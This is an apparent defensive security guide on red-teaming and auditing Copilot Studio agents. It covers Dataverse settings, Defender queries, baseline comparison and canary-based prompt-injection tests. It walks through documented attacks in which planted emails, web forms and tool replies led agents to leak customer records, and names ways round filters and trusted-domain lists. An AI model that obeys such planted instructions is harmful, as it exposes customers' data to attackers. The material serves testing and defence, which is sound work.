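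### What an MCP server receives

A vendor that runs an MCP server also receives a partial inventory of its customers' Copilot Studio agents. Each time Copilot Studio connects to the server, it sends the agent's name, its Entra and Dataverse IDs, its sign-in mode, the channel in use and the user's licence type. Pluto recorded these details by connecting an agent to its own test server. Copilot Studio connected twice when the maker added the server and once at the start of each new test chat.

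The channel detail lets the server's operator distinguish a chat in the maker's test window from a conversation in a live channel. A dishonest operator could supply harmless tool descriptions during tests and different ones to customers, so a red team that works only in the test window could miss the attack. The team should repeat some tests through the live channel that customers use.

A company that runs its own MCP servers can use their connection logs to identify every Copilot Studio agent that has used the servers, including any that the official lists leave out. Testers can also try to get an agent to list its own tools, but the model's answer may be incomplete.

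### Comparing two lists

In a hypothetical company, the security staff don't have the role needed to open the Power Platform inventory. They export 120 agents from the Entra list and 90 from Defender, then match them by ID. The two lists share 72 agents, with 48 only in Entra and 18 only in Defender, so the staff have found 138 different agents.

They can estimate how many they haven't seen with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish. The biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. The share of marked fish in a later catch then gives a rough idea of what share of the whole lake carries a mark. At the company, 72 of the 90 Defender agents, or 80 per cent, also appear in Entra. If those 90 are a fair sample, the Entra list holds about 80 per cent of all agents, and the total is 120 / 0.8 = 150. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists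 and divides by the number they share:

120 × 90 / 72 = 150

The estimate implies that 12 agents are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that being on one list makes an agent no more likely to be on the other. Microsoft's lists break this assumption. A recent agent in a well-managed environment tends to appear on both, while a connected subagent may appear on neither. Suppose the company has 200 agents. Two unrelated lists of 120 and 90 would share about 54. These lists share 72 because both tend to include the same easily found agents, so the formula still gives 150, and the staff expect 12 hidden agents when there are 62.

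Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the staff matched agents by name and missed 12 of the 72 shared entries because those agents had been renamed, the overlap would fall to 60 and the estimate would rise to 180. They should match by ID and remove deleted agents before calculating the estimate.

A second list made in a different way would give a better estimate. The staff could ask department heads which agents their people use, or read the connection logs of the company's own MCP servers. They should also find out why each of the 66 agents on only one list is missing from the other. The same cause, such as an old kind of identity or a missing registration, may have hidden other agents.

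## Which stored settings show what an agent is able to do?

A reviewer has to read an agent's settings to learn what it can do, because an inventory gives only its name. The most important settings determine who can reach the agent, which tools it has, whose account each tool uses, and which details of an action the model fills in itself. Copilot Studio keeps most of these settings in Dataverse, so a reviewer can read them without messaging the agent.

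### How Dataverse stores an agent

Copilot Studio gives each agent one record in a Dataverse table named bots. The record includes the agent's name and a number for its sign-in setting. According to Pluto Security, which has published Dataverse audit queries, 0 means no sign-in, 1 means a sign-in method the maker set up by hand, and 2 means sign-in with a Microsoft account.

Another table, botcomponents, has a record for every topic, subagent and MCP connection that the maker adds. Each record lists its owner, the agent it belongs to and the date it was last changed. A field called data contains the settings in YAML, a text format that groups labelled values by indentation. For a topic, the YAML lists the steps in order. For a subagent, it contains instructions and a description that helps the orchestrator decide when to hand over a request. For an MCP connection, it includes the label ModelContextProtocolMetadata,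 which a query can search for.

Pluto also identified which roles can read the component records. System Administrator, System Customizer, Support User, Service Reader and Service Writer can read all of them in an environment. The default Environment Maker role gives access only to the maker's own records. This applies to subagents, topics and MCP connections alike because they share a table. Pluto's instructions for the bots table assume an administrator's account.

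None of the broad roles suits an outside tester well. Service Reader also gives access to every stored conversation in the environment, including customers' messages, and System Customizer is meant for people who change the system. An administrator can avoid both problems by exporting the component records and giving the testers the files. Each environment has its own records, so the administrator must repeat the export for each one.

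Pluto's query for MCP connections needs correcting before use because it retrieves only the first 200 component records and then searches those for the MCP label. Pluto found 75 built-in topics in its own research, so an environment with a few agents could well exceed 200 records. The query would then miss any connections beyond those 200, without warning.

### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers described ten misconfigurations they see in customers' agents. Each comes with at least one ready-made query for advanced hunting, Defender's tool for searching security data. The table sorts the misconfigurations into four groups. Its field names come from Microsoft's reference page for AIAgentsInfo, the Defender table that the queries were written to search.

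| Group | Misconfiguration | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The whole organisation or a very broad group can use the agent | AccessControlPolicy is "Any" or "Any (multitenant)" |
| Access | The agent requires no sign-in | UserAuthenticationType is "None" |
| Access | Tools run on the maker's account | A tool's connection mode is "Maker" |
| Outgoing data | The agent sends risky web requests | A topic's request uses an unencrypted address, an unusual port or a Microsoft service that has its own connector |
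| Outgoing data | The agent can email data out | The model fills in the email tool's inputs, or the recipient is outside the company |
| Secrets | A topic or tool contains a password or key | The text matches a known key format |
| Neglect | Nobody uses the agent, tool or connection any more | Queries for 30 days without use or edits, and for unused tools |
| Neglect | MCP tools stay connected without review | A tool's settings contain ModelContextProtocolMetadata |
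| Neglect | The agent plans its own steps but has no instructions | The Instructions field is empty |
| Neglect | The agent's owner has left | The owner's account is disabled |

A reviewer should check whose credentials each tool uses, because Microsoft's article is inconsistent about the default. It states that tools use the end user's credentials unless the maker changes this, but also that certain tools use the maker's credentials by default.

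The queries for unusual ports and for services with connectors check only addresses that the maker typed in, not addresses that a topic builds from a variable. They also read only the top level of a topic's steps, so they would probably miss a request inside a conditional branch.

The query for secrets has larger gaps. It compares text with ten formats, including Amazon and Google keys, GitHub tokens and web addresses that contain a password. An ordinary password, such as a word followed by a year, matches none of them. The version on Microsoft's reference page returns only agents that have both a tool and a topic, so it skips agents from the newer building environment, which have no topics. It also doesn't search the maker's instructions. A crude search of the exported YAML and the instructions for words such as "password" and "key" would cover some of these gaps.

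Neglected agents are risky because, as Microsoft points out, people can still call an unused published agent, and a forgotten tool may still run on its maker's account. The query for missing instructions returns only agents whose instructions field is empty or reads "N/A", so it misses an agent whose only instruction is "be helpful".

Microsoft has since replaced the table behind these queries. In its transition guide, it told customers to move their saved queries by 1 July 2026. Microsoft calls the new table AgentInfo in that guide but AgentsInfo on its inventory page. Old queries need updated column names as well as the new table name. For example, Microsoft's list of the new columns no longer includes UserAuthenticationType, and sign-in details appear under ToolsAuthenticationType.

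A query that returns nothing may mean that no agent has the problem or that the query no longer works. To check, the blue team can keep one harmless agent with a deliberate mistake, such as an agent that requires no sign-in but has no tools or knowledge, and confirm that the query still returns it. A company without an Agent 365 licence can read the sign-in, channel and sharing settings from the Power Platform inventory, whose fields Microsoft documents as a preview, and the other settings from Dataverse.

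### A topic that repeats an outside server's reply

Suppose the support-desk maker adds a topic that asks a courier's server where a parcel is. In simplified form, Dataverse would store these steps:

```yaml
- kind: HttpRequestAction
  url: https://courier.example/parcel
  response: Topic.Reply
- kind: SendActivity
  activity: "{Topic.Reply}"
```

The agent saves the server's reply in a variable named Reply and sends whatever it contains to the customer as a message from the company. An attacker who controls the reply can therefore write to customers without having access to the agent. They might gain that control by breaking into the courier's systems or taking over a web address that the courier has abandoned. Pluto says that Microsoft's documentation presents this way of handling replies as the default pattern. In Pluto's test, an anonymous visitor received a clickable link and an urgent,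 numbered instruction to enter login details, and Copilot Studio's defences did not detect the attack.

A safer version lists the fields that the topic expects and puts them into a message that the maker controls:

```yaml
- kind: HttpRequestAction
  url: https://courier.example/parcel
  response: Topic.Reply
  responseSchema:
    type: object
    properties:
      status: { type: string }
      day: { type: string }
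- kind: SendActivity
  activity: "Parcel: {Topic.Reply.status}. Expected: {Topic.Reply.day}."
```

The message no longer includes extra paragraphs the server sends. But "string" means any text, so an attacker could still put a link in the status field. A safer design would have the server return a short code, such as 1 for "out for delivery", and the topic send the maker's own sentence for that code. If a topic has to show longer text from outside, Pluto suggests putting a fixed warning in front of it, though the orchestrator may drop the warning when it rewrites the answer.

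Pluto's query for this pattern returns topics that make a web request and send a message containing a whole variable. It would flag a harmless topic that greets the customer by name, so a reviewer has to open each result. It could miss a reply that the maker saved in a variable shared by the whole agent, because it matches only variables that belong to one topic.

### An email tool whose recipient the model chooses

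The support desk's email tool needs a recipient, a subject and a body. The maker can set a value for each of these inputs or let the orchestrator fill it in from the conversation and whatever the agent has read. If the maker leaves all three open, an attacker can write to the support desk with hidden instructions to look up another customer and send that customer's record to an address the attacker chooses. If the model follows them, it puts that address in the recipient field and the record in the body, and the tool sends the email as configured.

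Microsoft's query for this pattern returns agents that choose their own steps and have a tool with the operation name SendEmailV2 and no preset inputs. It would miss an agent whose maker preset only the subject line, even though the model still chooses the recipient. It would also miss a tool that sends from a shared mailbox, because that operation is named SharedMailboxSendEmailV2. Support desks are quite likely to use shared mailboxes. The reviewer should instead list every tool that can send something and check whether the model chooses the recipient.

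Microsoft recommends fixing the recipient in the tool's settings where possible. This suits an agent that sends a weekly report to one manager, but the support desk agent writes to a different customer each time. Its maker could fill the recipient field from the sender's address on the incoming email, without involving the model. The agent could then send data only to the sender, but the lookup tool would still need its own limit, since the sender may be the attacker.

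### Reading the support desk's settings

The settings of the support-desk agent might look like this after an export, with the YAML turned into plain words.

| Setting | Value | What the reviewer should flag |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One support employee | Nobody else is responsible if this person leaves |
| Sign-in | Microsoft account | Nothing, but the setting covers chats and not incoming email |
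| Sharing and channel | Support team, through Teams | Nothing |
| Trigger | Any new email in the support inbox | Strangers write the text that the agent reads |
| Instructions | Answer questions about orders and deliveries, look up the customer first, be friendly | No rule on whose details a reply may contain |
| Knowledge | Returns policy and delivery page | Find out who can edit them |
| Customer lookup | Maker's account, with the customer left to the model | The model can request any record the maker can open |
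| Send email | All inputs left to the model | The model chooses the recipient and the content |
| Approval | None | Nobody checks a reply before it leaves |
| Subagents and MCP servers | None | Nothing, but save this as the starting point |

The trigger, the lookup and the email tool are worth checking first, because together they supply all three of Willison's ingredients. A rule in the instructions is worth adding, but nothing would force the agent to follow it.

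Microsoft's ready-made queries would return only part of this. They would find the maker's account behind the lookup and might find the email tool, depending on which operation it uses. None of them checks whether outsiders can set off a trigger, but a team could write such a query using the Triggers column in the new table. The example help-desk agent in Microsoft's article has a database connection and no sign-in, and it shows more than half of the ten misconfigurations. The query for missing sign-in finds that agent but not the support desk, which has sign-in turned on but also has an email trigger that bypasses it.

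The settings show that the lookup runs under the maker's account, but not that this account can open 40,000 records. Only the database's own permissions show that, so the reviewer has to ask the person who runs the database.

### Why one review is not enough

Safe settings may become unsafe, sometimes because of changes made outside the company. The operator of an MCP server can reword a tool description after the maker has approved it. Pluto Security found that Copilot Studio keeps the descriptions it fetches for a chat until that session ends, so a reworded description affects only chats that start after the change. The maker's configuration page shows the description from the last time the maker opened that page.

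Colleagues can also change a shared agent by attaching a subagent that the agent's owner may be unable to read. The Completion setting defaults to "Don't respond", so the parent agent adds nothing after the subagent answers, and the subagent's text can reach the user word for word. The chat doesn't show which agent wrote the reply. Reviewers should flag this default in agents that handle personnel, money or legal questions. A fixed reply gives the maker the most control. Pluto also suggests letting the parent's model write the final reply, but that model would still read the subagent's text and might repeat it.

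Microsoft's reference page distinguishes child agents, which exist inside the main agent, from connected agents, which have their own settings and management. The hidden records that Pluto describes fit Microsoft's description of child agents. To review a connected agent, a reviewer has to find and read another complete agent, which may belong to a different department. The old hunting table had a column for each kind, but the new one has a column only for connected agents, so a team that relied on the old child agent column should look for child agents in Dataverse.

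The change log may miss changes to an agent's settings. Datadog Security Labs described how someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's sign-in requirement, switched off the recording of anonymous conversations and published the agent without those changes appearing in the log. Comparing the settings themselves would still have revealed the missing sign-in requirement.

### Comparing with a saved baseline

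A baseline is a dated copy of the settings that a reviewer has read and accepted. For each agent, it should contain the bots record, every component record with its YAML, and the tool descriptions from each MCP server. A scheduled job, perhaps daily, exports the same material again and lists the differences. Pluto's queries are a starting point for the Dataverse part, and companies with the licence can use Defender's snapshots as another copy.

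For MCP tools, the job should request the descriptions from the server itself, as Pluto recommends, because the Dataverse record of the connection may stay the same when the server's operator changes the text. A dishonest operator could recognise the job and send it a harmless version, so the team should also check the tool descriptions that the orchestrator quotes in transcripts of live conversations.

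Copilot Studio saves a maker's changes in Dataverse, but they take effect only when the maker publishes them. A daily comparison of the exported YAML with a baseline can therefore catch a dangerous change before it reaches customers. If someone published a change and reversed it between two exports, the YAML would match the baseline but its last-modified date would be newer, so the comparison should include dates as well as text.

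Most differences will be harmless, such as a new greeting or a corrected opening time. If every difference raises an alert, the blue team will soon stop reading the alerts, so it makes sense to send a reviewer only the changes that widen what the agent can do or who can influence it. These include a weaker sign-in setting, a new tool or trigger, a switch to the maker's account, a recipient that the model now chooses, a new subagent, and any change to an MCP description. After the reviewer accepts a change, the new version becomes the baseline.

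### What automated analysis has found

Reading the settings of hundreds of agents by hand is slow. Researchers have used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to automate a similar task for agents that developers write as programs.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool that turns an agent's source code into a graph. The points are agents, models, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules, and the lines show what can call what and where information can travel. The tool reports a risk when text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the text can enter the details of that call. The support desk's email tool fits this pattern.

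The researchers ran it on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, and it reported 4,357 such risks in 238 of them (4.4 per cent). The most common risk, sending data outside, appeared in 129 projects. The researchers checked 100 findings by hand and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but the tool at the end of it was fairly harmless, for example because it could only read from a database. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no findings and discovered nine missed risks, so a clean result from such a tool is useful but not conclusive.

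*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) adds a test to the analysis. The tool also builds a graph from source code and settings, but it marks known weaknesses and existing safeguards on the graph. It then looks for paths that lead to dangerous operations from places where an attacker could supply text. A language model writes an attack for each path and tries it on the running agent in a conversation of up to five turns. In five open-source coding agents, the tool found 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent on average. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws.

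The same study compared three tools on Langflow, a visual builder that lets people make agents without much programming. AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, the testing tool AgentFuzz confirmed three, and Agent Audit, which only reads code, confirmed none. The researchers analysed the code of Langflow itself, so the result concerns flaws in a vendor's platform and doesn't show how often the agents people build there are unsafe.

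Neither tool can currently analyse a Copilot Studio agent because both need source code, and Wang and colleagues expressly exclude low-code agents. Their method could still be adapted. Much of AgentFlow's analysis identifies from code which tools each agent has, and Dataverse already lists this. A script could use Dataverse's records to draw the support desk's graph, with lines from the inbox to the orchestrator and from there to the lookup and the email tool.

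Such a script would probably give too many warnings. An orchestrator that chooses its own steps can pass almost anything it reads to almost any of its tools, so the graph would flag nearly every agent that reads outside text and can send email. To be useful, the graph would also have to record which inputs the maker has fixed, which account each tool uses and which actions need a person's approval. Neither study tested this kind of graph, so AgentFlow's 73 per cent doesn't show how often the script's warnings would be right.

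## How do teams test whether outside content can take over an agent?

The support desk's settings show that a stranger's email reaches the orchestrator and that the orchestrator can send email to any address, but not whether the model would follow an instruction hidden in that email. To find out, the red team plants a harmless instruction where an attacker could put a harmful one, lets the agent do its ordinary work, and checks whether it followed the instruction.

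### Where outside text gets in

The team first lists every route by which text reaches the orchestrator and who could write to each route. The support-desk agent has only some of the routes in this table, but its maker could add the others later.

| Route | Who could plant text there | When the orchestrator reads it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Anyone who can chat with the agent | At once |
| Email | Anyone who has the inbox's address | When the email sets off the trigger |
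| Form | Anyone who can fill it in, such as a website visitor | When the submission starts the agent, or when someone asks about it |
| Record | Customers who enter their own details, employees, other programs | When a lookup returns the record |
| Web page or document | Its owner, or anyone who can edit or comment on it | When a search or browsing tool returns it |
| Tool response | The operator of the outside server, or someone who has broken into it | When the tool answers |
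| Tool description | The operator of the MCP server | In every new chat session, even if the agent never uses the tool |
| Subagent | The colleague who attached it or can edit it | When the orchestrator hands it a request |

On some routes, the agent can read outside text long after it enters the system. A form submission may become a customer record that the orchestrator reads weeks later, when an employee asks about that customer. The team should note both where the text enters and what makes the agent read it.

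The agent's reply gives few clues about which route outside content took. Pluto Security found that Copilot Studio's chat window doesn't show where a sentence came from, so a line from an outside server looks just like the maker's own wording. Testers can tell the routes apart by using a different canary on each one.

Some routes are easier to test than others. To test user messages, the team needs only access to the chat. Researchers at the security company Tenable used that route in December 2025 to get a Copilot Studio agent to disclose several customers' records against its instructions. To test tool responses and descriptions, the team needs a server it controls, because it has no right to make the real courier's server send odd text. Other people's assistants may also read a test page on the public web, so the team should put it at an address nobody would guess and take it down afterwards.

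### A test of the email route

The test runs on a copy of the support-desk agent, with invented customers and a mail sink that keeps every reply inside the company.

1. Write down the effect that will count as success, such as a reply that ends with an invented code.
2. Email the inbox an ordinary question about a parcel, and keep the reply and the transcript.
3. Send the same email with a canary instruction added, a line that asks for the invented code at the end of the reply.
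4. Look for the code in the mail sink.
5. Find the code in the transcript, and follow it from the incoming email to the tool that sent the reply.

Testers define a successful attack before the test so that they don't count any strange reply as one. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which the security company Forcepoint did this, then ran ordinary and manipulated emails through an email summariser. The hidden instruction worked on every run, but the summariser had no defences, so the result doesn't carry over to a platform that filters what its agents read.

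The ordinary email in the second step is the control. If the agent's reply to it also contained the code, the code would be left over from an earlier test. The control also shows how the agent words a normal answer, which gives testers something to compare against when its answer to a manipulated email is vague.

The fifth step requires a wait because Copilot Studio doesn't write a transcript to Dataverse until well after the conversation ends. Pluto measured the delay for ten transcripts over two days and got between 29.8 and 30.3 minutes each time, which suggests a scheduled job. The tester can send a batch of emails and read the transcripts together.

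The transcript includes the orchestrator's stated reason for each step. When Pluto planted an obvious attack, the stored reasoning labeled it an injection and listed the attack's goals. If an attack succeeds, the code should appear first in the trigger's data and then in the text the orchestrator gave the email tool. If it appears first in a customer record, the agent picked it up there and the tester has found a second route. The orchestrator's stated reason is also text the model generated and may not be the real cause of its choice, so the comparison with the control is better evidence.

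If the agent adds the code, the test has shown that it follows a stranger's instructions, but not that the stranger can steal anything. The next email can ask for another invented customer's details, and the one after that can ask the agent to send them to a different address. If the agent adds the code but never returns the other customer's record, something between the model and the database is blocking the request. If testers tried the full theft first and it failed, they wouldn't know which step had stopped it.

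### When the canary doesn't appear

If the code doesn't appear, the model may have resisted the instruction, or it may never have received it. The tester can check by planting a plain fact in the same place and asking the agent about it.

When Pluto connected an agent to a private SharePoint site, the document on the site didn't appear in the agent's answers until Pluto made the site public. Even the agent's maker, who owned the site's group, couldn't get answers from it before then. Copilot Studio had indexed the site through an account belonging to Microsoft, not the maker's. That protects private documents, but a tester who had planted an instruction in this one would have seen no effect and might have wrongly concluded that the model had resisted it.

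An MCP tool can cause the same confusion. The agent cannot use the tool until a user switches on the connection, so a tester who skips this step never reaches the tool. In Pluto's tests, even a server that required no sign-in needed this step.

Text left over from an earlier attempt can also spoil a test. Pluto opened the same public demo page in two browser sessions, and nothing planted in the first carried over to the second. A new session therefore gives a clean start in a chat. Records, forms and documents keep planted text until someone deletes it, so the team needs a list of where it put each canary.

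A single test that shows no effect proves little, even if it was clean, because the agent can respond differently to the same email on the next try.

### Copilot Studio's two defences

Pluto identified two separate defences against injection in Copilot Studio, one visible to the user and one silent.

The visible defence responds to text that looks like an order to the model, such as a line labelled as an instruction to the assistant or a demand to leave out disclaimers. The agent then adds a security notice to its reply, describing the attempt and stating that it ignored the order. The transcript also includes the agent's reasoning.

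The silent defence seems to respond to signs that a source is untrustworthy, such as links, requests to contact someone, or a place that shouldn't be giving official advice. The agent plays the content down and gives the user a vague answer, such as that it couldn't retrieve verified information. It doesn't tell the user that a defence has acted, and the transcript contains no explanation. Pluto inferred this from the agent's behaviour, not from a description by Microsoft, so some of these vague answers may be ordinary caution by the model.

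Pluto clearly tested the visible defence on two routes, replies from web servers and MCP tool descriptions, and the defence held up on both. Pluto also lists subagents' instructions among the routes it covered, but elsewhere says it didn't test this defence on them. It didn't test text from web searches at all.

Neither defence stopped planted text that read like ordinary business writing, and the links in that text reached the user on all three routes. That makes phishing easier, but it is a smaller effect than data theft. Pluto's results don't show that similar wording could make an agent open a customer record and email it to a stranger, so a red team has to test that separately.

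The team should therefore try each route with at least two kinds of canary, one that reads like an order and one that reads like part of a normal email. If it uses only the first kind, the security notices will make the agent look safer than it is. Pluto has kept private the wording that got past the defences while Microsoft considers its reports. A red team has the same reason to keep its own wording out of widely shared documents.

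A blue team that counts security notices will mostly detect clumsy attacks, so it could also watch for a sudden run of vague answers to questions the agent normally handles. A broken knowledge source would produce the same pattern, though.

### The replica of McKinsey's agent

Stealing data through prompt injection requires Willison's three ingredients and a model that follows the injected instructions. Researchers have demonstrated the full attack on several no-code platforms, and comparing the cases shows which part of it each vendor fixed.

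In October 2024 Microsoft published a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent read a shared inbox, looked up a customer's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person. Researchers at Zenity built a simplified copy and attacked it. They described the results in two parts, in June and July 2025.

The attack came through the inbox, which accepted mail from anyone. According to the first part, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, an email with planted instructions made the agent reply with the names of its knowledge sources. A second email made it list its tools, including the internal one that Copilot Studio uses to search knowledge.

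The second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the researchers then used those names. One email asked for the contents of a file that matched customers to their account managers, and the agent sent back the whole file. The file had only about ten rows, though Zenity estimates that an agent could leak about 100 at once. Another email made the agent use its Salesforce tool to fetch customer records, and dozens of them arrived in a single message. No employee had to click on anything.

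The Salesforce data came from a test copy of the product, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Zenity didn't attack McKinsey's own agent, which may have had checks that a promotional video wouldn't mention.

Zenity had reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward. Zenity Labs tested the fix and concluded that it was mainly a filter that recognises injected text. Zenity's original emails stopped working, but the agent could still read mail from strangers, open customer records and write to any address, so a differently worded email might still succeed. Zenity recommends that makers list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. That would suit an agent that handles mail from a few suppliers, but not one that runs a support desk.

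### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Noma Security's ForcedLeak attack targeted Salesforce's Agentforce through a web form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website and saves each submission as a lead, meaning a possible customer. Noma submitted a form containing instructions, including questions for the agent to answer. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent also answered the planted questions, as Willison explains in *ForcedLeak*. Most of them were harmless, but one asked for the email addresses of the company's leads.

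The attack got the data out by using planted text to instruct the agent to end its answer with an image whose web address contained the stolen email addresses. When the page tried to load the image, it would send that web address, including the email addresses, to whoever ran the image server.

Salesforce had a rule against this: its pages could load images only from domains on a trusted list. But one of those domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). The list was presumably safe when Salesforce wrote it, but became unsafe when the registration lapsed. A reviewer who finds a list of trusted domains in an agent's settings should check who owns each one today.

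Salesforce recovered the domain and began to block agents from sending output to web addresses that a customer hasn't marked as trusted. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had made these changes by 8 September 2025, before Noma published its findings on 25 September. The changes block the route used to send data out and don't depend on the model's judgement, so they should also stop a more sophisticated injection that uses the same route. They don't stop the model from following instructions in the form.

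### Capsule's findings in both products

In April 2026 Capsule Security reported attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), text in a SharePoint form could make a connected Copilot Studio agent use its actions to email customer data to an attacker. In Agentforce, Capsule used a public lead form, as Noma had. The agent treated the text in the form as trusted instructions and sent lead data out by email.

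Both attacks got around the kind of repair the vendor had made before. Microsoft's 2025 filter had stopped Zenity's emails, but Capsule's text arrived through a form and got past whatever filters were then in place. Salesforce had restricted web addresses, but Capsule got data out by email. When a team retests after a repair, it should change the entry or the exit and keep the rest of the chain the same, because the vendor may have blocked only the original email.

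| Attack | Public | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica in Copilot Studio | June and July 2025 | Critical, according to Microsoft | April 2025, mainly a filter for injected text |
| ForcedLeak in Agentforce | September 2025 | 9.4 out of 10 | By 8 September 2025, limits on web addresses and recovery of the domain |
| Capsule's SharePoint form in Copilot Studio | April 2026 | 7.5 out of 10 | 15 January 2026, a patch by Microsoft |
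| Capsule's lead form in Agentforce | April 2026 | Reported as critical, without a CVE entry | Confirmation by a person before the agent sends email, now on by default |

The scores come from CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and are a poor guide to which attack matters more to a particular company. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) breaks down the SharePoint flaw's score of 7.5. The attacker needs no account and no help from a user and can read confidential data, but can't change data or stop the service. ForcedLeak scored higher even though it needed an employee to ask about the planted lead. Microsoft rates the SharePoint flaw critical, the top level on its own scale, but a 7.5 is only high under CVSS.

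It's unclear whether the patch for the SharePoint flaw was complete. Claw Times reported that it didn't fully prevent the theft. But Capsule had told Microsoft about the flaw in November 2025, and the leak it demonstrated may date from before the patch. Any company with an agent that reads SharePoint forms can use a canary to check whether its own agent is still vulnerable.

The two vendors also disagreed about who was responsible for the problem. Microsoft's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, classes the flaw as command injection, a type of software bug that the vendor has to fix. According to CSO Online (2026), Salesforce first called the email exit "configuration-specific", which makes it a matter of the customer's settings. Claw Times reported that Salesforce later made human confirmation the default for email actions. Customers can't rely on that default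 without checking, because an agent's settings may differ from it.

### Laboratory results and commercial interests

All of these thefts took place in the researchers' own test setups. SecurityWeek's headline, *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, suggests a real theft, but the article says only that the attack "could have been used" for theft. STAR Labs lists the SharePoint flaw as not exploited. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, so someone counting entries there could mistake a demonstration for a crime.

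Many of the researchers also sell protection against what they find. Zenity offers a platform for securing agents, and Noma had recently raised $100 million for its own when it published ForcedLeak. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) is suspicious of such reports by instinct, because too many are overhyped, but still calls Zenity's findings sobering. The vendors' responses are stronger evidence than the researchers' own accounts. Microsoft reproduced Zenity's attack and paid for it, which it had no commercial reason to do if the attack didn't work. That confirms the flaw existed but doesn't show how many real agents had it.

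### Injection in use

To find out what attackers try, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. It looked for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, hints to AI summarisers, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI tools away from a site. A small number of pages had instructions meant to steal data, and some had instructions for the reader's assistant to delete files. Google thought most of these came from individual website owners running experiments or playing jokes, and it saw little use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

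Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't say how many pages that percentage is based on, so the rise may reflect only a few cases. The figures are also ten months old.

In 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the more alarming conclusion that attackers are "actively" using the technique as a weapon. It describes twelve cases and, separately, a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attempt worked on a reviewer in real use.

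The most common aim in Unit 42's cases, at 28.6 per cent, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output. Attempts to destroy data came second, at 14.2 per cent. Unit 42 gives these attempts its highest rating, critical, but it rates each case by intent because it rarely knows what happened. A line telling an AI to delete its database is therefore rated critical even if no agent that read it had a database to delete.

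Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists prompt injections that Forcepoint found on live websites, including attempts to steal passwords for online services, redirect donations and delete backups. One page contains instructions for the AI to send $5,000 through PayPal. The same site is among Unit 42's twelve cases, so adding the two lists together would count it twice. Sewani treats the exact amount and the step-by-step directions as signs of a serious attack, whereas Google might have classed a similar page as a prank. Neither Sewani nor Unit 42 reports that anyone lost the money.

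Two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler give better evidence of real criminal intent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes how the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them. One site posed as software documentation and carried instructions for programming agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. The other site imitated a cryptocurrency service. Two models classified it as genuine, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site to compare. The only known victims of the campaigns were Zscaler's test agents.

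Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint looked only at web pages, so their findings offer the support desk little reassurance. Instructions that someone emails to a company's inbox or types into its form would never turn up there, and only the company can look for them. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce customers were advised to search their stored leads for unusual submissions, and the support-desk team can search its old emails in the same way. False alarms are likely, because phrases used in attacks also appear in security newsletters and vendors' warnings. Sewani suggests checking whether the text is hidden from human readers and whether it addresses an AI directly or only quotes an example.

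## How do teams test whose permissions an agent uses?

An agent that follows a planted instruction can do only what its accounts allow, so the red team has to find out whose account each tool uses and how much more that account can reach than the person using the agent can. The settings show which account a tool uses, but the team can learn what that account lets other people see only by testing with real sign-ins.

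### The confused deputy

Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when it uses its wide access for someone who has less. It is a deputy because it acts for another person, and confused because it doesn't check whether that person could do the same thing alone. A hotel receptionist with a master key makes this mistake by opening room 12 for anyone who asks, which lets a visitor in without stealing the key.

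BeyondTrust gives the example of an agent in the chat program Slack that answers questions about Jira, a system for tracking work. If the agent signs in to Jira as its maker, everyone who can message it can read what the maker can read. These people may include subcontractors with guest access to a few Slack channels. They can get the information by asking an ordinary question, without prompt injection.

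Some makers deliberately run an agent's tools under their own accounts. Pentyala (2025) describes an agent that lets users submit or view records in a Dataverse environment they can't open themselves. Microsoft recommends the maker's account for low-risk lookups, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postcode, and the user's own account where only some people may see the data. A tool that runs under its maker's account is therefore not a flaw in itself, so the red team has to show what extra access the tool gives, and to whom.

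### Excess access

Excess access is everything the agent can reach minus everything its user can reach. The support-desk lookup runs on the maker's account, which can open 40,000 customer records, and an ordinary support employee can open 600. If the 600 lie within the 40,000, the excess for that employee is:

40,000 − 600 = 39,400

If the maker can't open all of the employee's records, the team should subtract only the overlap. For example, if 100 of the employee's records belong to a region that the maker can't open, the overlap is 500 and the excess is 39,500.

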